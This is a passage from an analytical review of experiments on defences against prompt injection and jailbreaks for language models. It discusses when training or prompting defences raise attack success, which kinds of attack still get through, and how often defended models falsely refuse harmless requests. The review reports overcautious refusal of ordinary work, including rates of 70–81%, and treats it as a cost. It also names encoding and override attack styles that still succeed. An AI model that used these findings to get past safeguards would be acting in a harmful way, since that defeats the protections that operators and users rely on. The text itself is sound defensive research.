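The Meta SecAlign figures seem to avoid the selection problem. False refusal rates of 0.2% and 0.6% are impossible with the 61 harmless prompts in the selected set, but they fit the full set of 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts that Li and Zhao used elsewhere. On that set, attack success rose from 20.4% to 32.0%, a rise too large to be due to chance.

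However, Meta SecAlign is designed to receive outside text in a separately labelled message. The defence made attacks more successful when this test put them in the user's message, which the model is trained to treat as trusted. When Li and Zhao used the intended label, the model refused 79.6% of attacks overall, the same as without the training.

Li and Zhao's objection that a developer would have to know which text is hostile before labelling it seems too strong. An agent's software can usually label text by whether it came from the user or a web page, without judging the content. The objection is stronger when a user pastes in text from elsewhere.

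#### Did the models learn surface cues?

Li and Zhao blame shortcuts that models learn in training. Attacks in the training data often contain words like "ignore" and "override", so a model can do well by reacting to those words instead of working out what the text is meant to do. The false refusals fit this account. StruQ's Llama refused about 70% of harmless technical texts containing such words, whatever their topic. SecAlign's Llama refused only 3% of those on general topics, but 45% of those on security.

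Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found a similar shortcut in a more controlled test. They put two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt. The StruQ version of Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the original model. Injected instructions tend to come late in a prompt, and the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever came last. The experiment measured only false refusals and lost accuracy, so it doesn't show that the defence made attacks more successful.

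Surface cues explain the missed attacks less well. Attacks that hid their wording with an encoding succeeded 86% of the time against StruQ and 81% against SecAlign, which fits this explanation. But attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, which a word-matching model should catch, still succeeded 68% and 75% of the time. The figures are also a little suspect, because all three kinds of attack have higher success rates against StruQ than the overall rate of 63%.

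A new shortcut also can't make a model miss attacks it used to refuse unless the training weakens whatever made it refuse them. Any real backfire here is therefore at least partly due to damage to earlier training.

In Li and Zhao's example of SecAlign's training data, the preferred response is a short reasoned refusal: it declines and adds that the file seems to contain adversarial instructions. They didn't test a version trained on the same refusals without the reason.

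### Damage to earlier training

Defence training can damage a model's ordinary abilities. The SecAlign version of Mistral finished 1% of Li and Zhao's 97 agent tasks, compared with 51% for the original model. But an agent that fails ordinary tasks isn't necessarily easier to attack, because it may also fail to carry out the attacker's instructions. Damage to a model's earlier safety training is more directly dangerous.

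The best evidence for that comes from Ri and colleagues, who added nine safety methods to the four reasoning models in their study of early decisions. They tested the models on the same harmful requests with and without each method, so the comparison fits the strict definition. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded for three of the models.

| Method | What it adds | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
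|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 86.9 | 47.3 | 26.5 |
| PSR | Regular checks for harm while the model reasons | 86.9 | 32.7 | 29.8 |
| SafeRemind | Safety reminders while the model reasons | 80.8 | 33.3 | 21.3 |
| SafePath | A sentence about safety at the start of the reasoning | 68.2 | 31.9 | 22.5 |
| ThinkSafe | Training on the model's own safe reasoning | 30.9 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| STAIR | Training on structured reasoning, then on preferences | 53.8 | 47.5 | 26.4 |
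| RAPO | Reinforcement learning that fits the safety analysis to the risk | 34.7 | 55.4 | 44.0 |
| R1-ACT | Training on short reasoning that refuses early | 57.0 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| SafeKey | Reasoning like STAR-1's, with extra weight on a key sentence | 56.3 | 52.7 | 71.0 |
| STAR-1 | Training on 1,000 examples of reasoning from safety policies | 41.0 | 35.8 | 71.7 |

Every trained method lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B, which had complied with most attacks before the training. On GPT-OSS-20B, four of the six methods raised attack success. That model started with the lowest attack success of the four, and OpenAI had already trained it to reason about safety rules, so it had the most robustness to lose.

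STAR-1 and SafeKey seem to have replaced that earlier training with something weaker. Both adjust all of the model's parameters so that it imitates reasoning from an outside source. After STAR-1, GPT-OSS-20B also refused 15% of harmless requests instead of 45%, so it had become more willing to answer in general. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own reasoning and discourages large changes to its original behaviour, lowered attack success to 19%.

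This comparison doesn't isolate the source of the reasoning, because ThinkSafe also changes far fewer parameters. Ri and colleagues kept each method's original training settings for every model, and STAR-1's settings may suit GPT-OSS-20B badly. A similar mismatch could explain RAPO's results. RAPO raised attack success on GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the two models for which the researchers had to adapt the method to a different output format, but lowered it on the two that needed no adaptation. On one of those, Olmo-3-7B-Think, attack success fell from 71% to 18%.

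Most of the improvements had a price. ThinkSafe cut attack success on Qwen3-8B by 56 points, but false refusals rose from 6% to 45%.

#### Why Ri and colleagues set R1-ACT aside

R1-ACT trains a model on 959 harmful instructions, each paired with brief reasoning that notes the instruction is harmful and needs no further thought. The method raised attack success on three of the four models and false refusals on all four. Ri and colleagues concluded that it had failed as a defence and left it out of their later analysis of how training changes a model's reasoning.

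R1-ACT was excluded even though it lowered attack success on Qwen3-8B by 30 points, while STAR-1 and SafeKey stayed in the analysis despite much larger increases on GPT-OSS-20B, so the exclusion doesn't rank R1-ACT below them. R1-ACT's failure also isn't good evidence against short reasons. STAR-1's fuller reasoning did better on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning but worse on GPT-OSS-20B, and the two methods differ in their requests and in how much of the model they retrain. Users don't see any of this reasoning, so the results provide little evidence about the refusals they read.

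#### Other tests of training on reasons

*Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* contains weak evidence of another backfire. Singh (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in a repeated game of cooperation, rewarding some for moral actions and others for moral reasoning. The models then chose one of four options in each of 30 ethical dilemmas, with added instructions meant to give them an immoral persona. Singh scored their choices from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less ethical ones.

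The most effective persona was a fictional character. Under this persona, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score rose from 0.246 without training to 0.288 after training on moral reasoning. With only 30 dilemmas, that difference could easily be chance, and the same training made the model much more resistant to the other four personas. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the training lowered the score under the fictional persona from 0.265 to 0.125. Rewarding actions instead of reasoning lowered it to 0.131, so rewarding the reasons seems to have made little difference. The models in this study were making choices rather than refusing requests, so the study didn't test refusal style.

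In *FalseReject*, by contrast, training on structured reasoning didn't raise the success of any attack tested. No published experiment seems to show that training on visible, explained refusals made attacks more successful than they were without that training.

### New openings for an attacker

A defence can also make attacks more successful by changing what the model reads. The clearest examples are defences that rewrite the request or add text to it.

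*When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six open models. "Backfire" refers mostly to false refusals, lost accuracy and higher costs. For example, Self-Defend has the model examine a request before answering. It cut Mistral's compliance with harmful questions to 1%, but Mistral then refused 81% of harmless questions.

They also measured how often each model answered the harmful questions in XSTest, which are plain questions rather than jailbreaks, so the results concern basic safety more than resistance to attack. In 22 of the 65 model-defence pairs tested, compliance was higher with the defence than without it. Most of those increases were small, and some must be noise. For example, the measured rate rose by 2 points on two models with LlamaGuard, which can't turn a refusal into compliance because it only checks finished answers and blocks bad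 ones.

With roughly 200 questions per test, five increases are large enough to take seriously.

| Model | Defence | Complied without it | Complied with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Paraphrase | 7.5% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PriorityGoal | 7.5% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Retokenization | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Retokenization | 18.1% | 33.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Self-Paraphrase | 11.1% | 21.0% |

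Self-Paraphrase has the model reword a request before answering it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the rewording often preserves the harmful intent. That would explain why the defence doesn't help, but not why compliance on Llama quadrupled. Perhaps the new wording is milder and no longer triggers a refusal, or perhaps it sometimes makes the request harmless, so the model answers it. Retokenization, which breaks words into unusual fragments, could also hide the wording that triggers refusals.

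PriorityGoal is an instruction to put safety first. Its effect on Llama looks more like damage to general ability, because the model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 81% to 8%. Qwen2-7B lost even more accuracy, but its compliance rose by less than 4 points, so general damage doesn't reliably make a model less safe. On Mistral, PriorityGoal cut compliance from 28% to 11%. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the wording of refusals in any of these tests.

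#### Sample refusals in the prompt

One experiment did show the model explained refusals. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, began with a prompt that told the model its task was to give safe answers, then added three sample conversations. In one version, the assistant in the samples answered harmless questions, such as one about the capital of France. In the other, it refused harmful requests and gave a short reason. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over six jailbreaks applied to the 520 requests in AdvBench.

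| Model | No defence | Safety prompt only | With harmless samples | With explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 21.0 | 3.5 | 24.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.5 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 15.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 48.0 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

The harmless samples backfired on Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B-Chat, where attack success was 3 to 4 points higher than with no defence. On HarmBench, adding samples to the same prompt backfired on Llama again but not on Qwen. Wang and colleagues think the samples draw the model's attention away from the safety instruction. That could cancel the instruction's benefit, but it shouldn't make attacks more successful than they are with no instruction. A simpler possibility is that three helpful answers in a row encourage the model to give a fourth.

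The explained refusals never raised attack success above the undefended level in these tests, but they undid much of the safety prompt's benefit on three of the five models. When the prompt described the model as a safe assistant instead of giving it a task, the same samples reduced attack success on three models and raised it on the two versions of Qwen3-8B. With reasoning on, the rate rose from 9% to 22%, still well below 48%.

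These mixed results might come from the reasons, the refusals themselves or just the extra text. Wang and colleagues didn't test sample refusals without a reason. Each of their sample refusals seems to consist of a stock sentence of refusal followed by the reason, so deleting everything after the first sentence would allow that comparison without any training.
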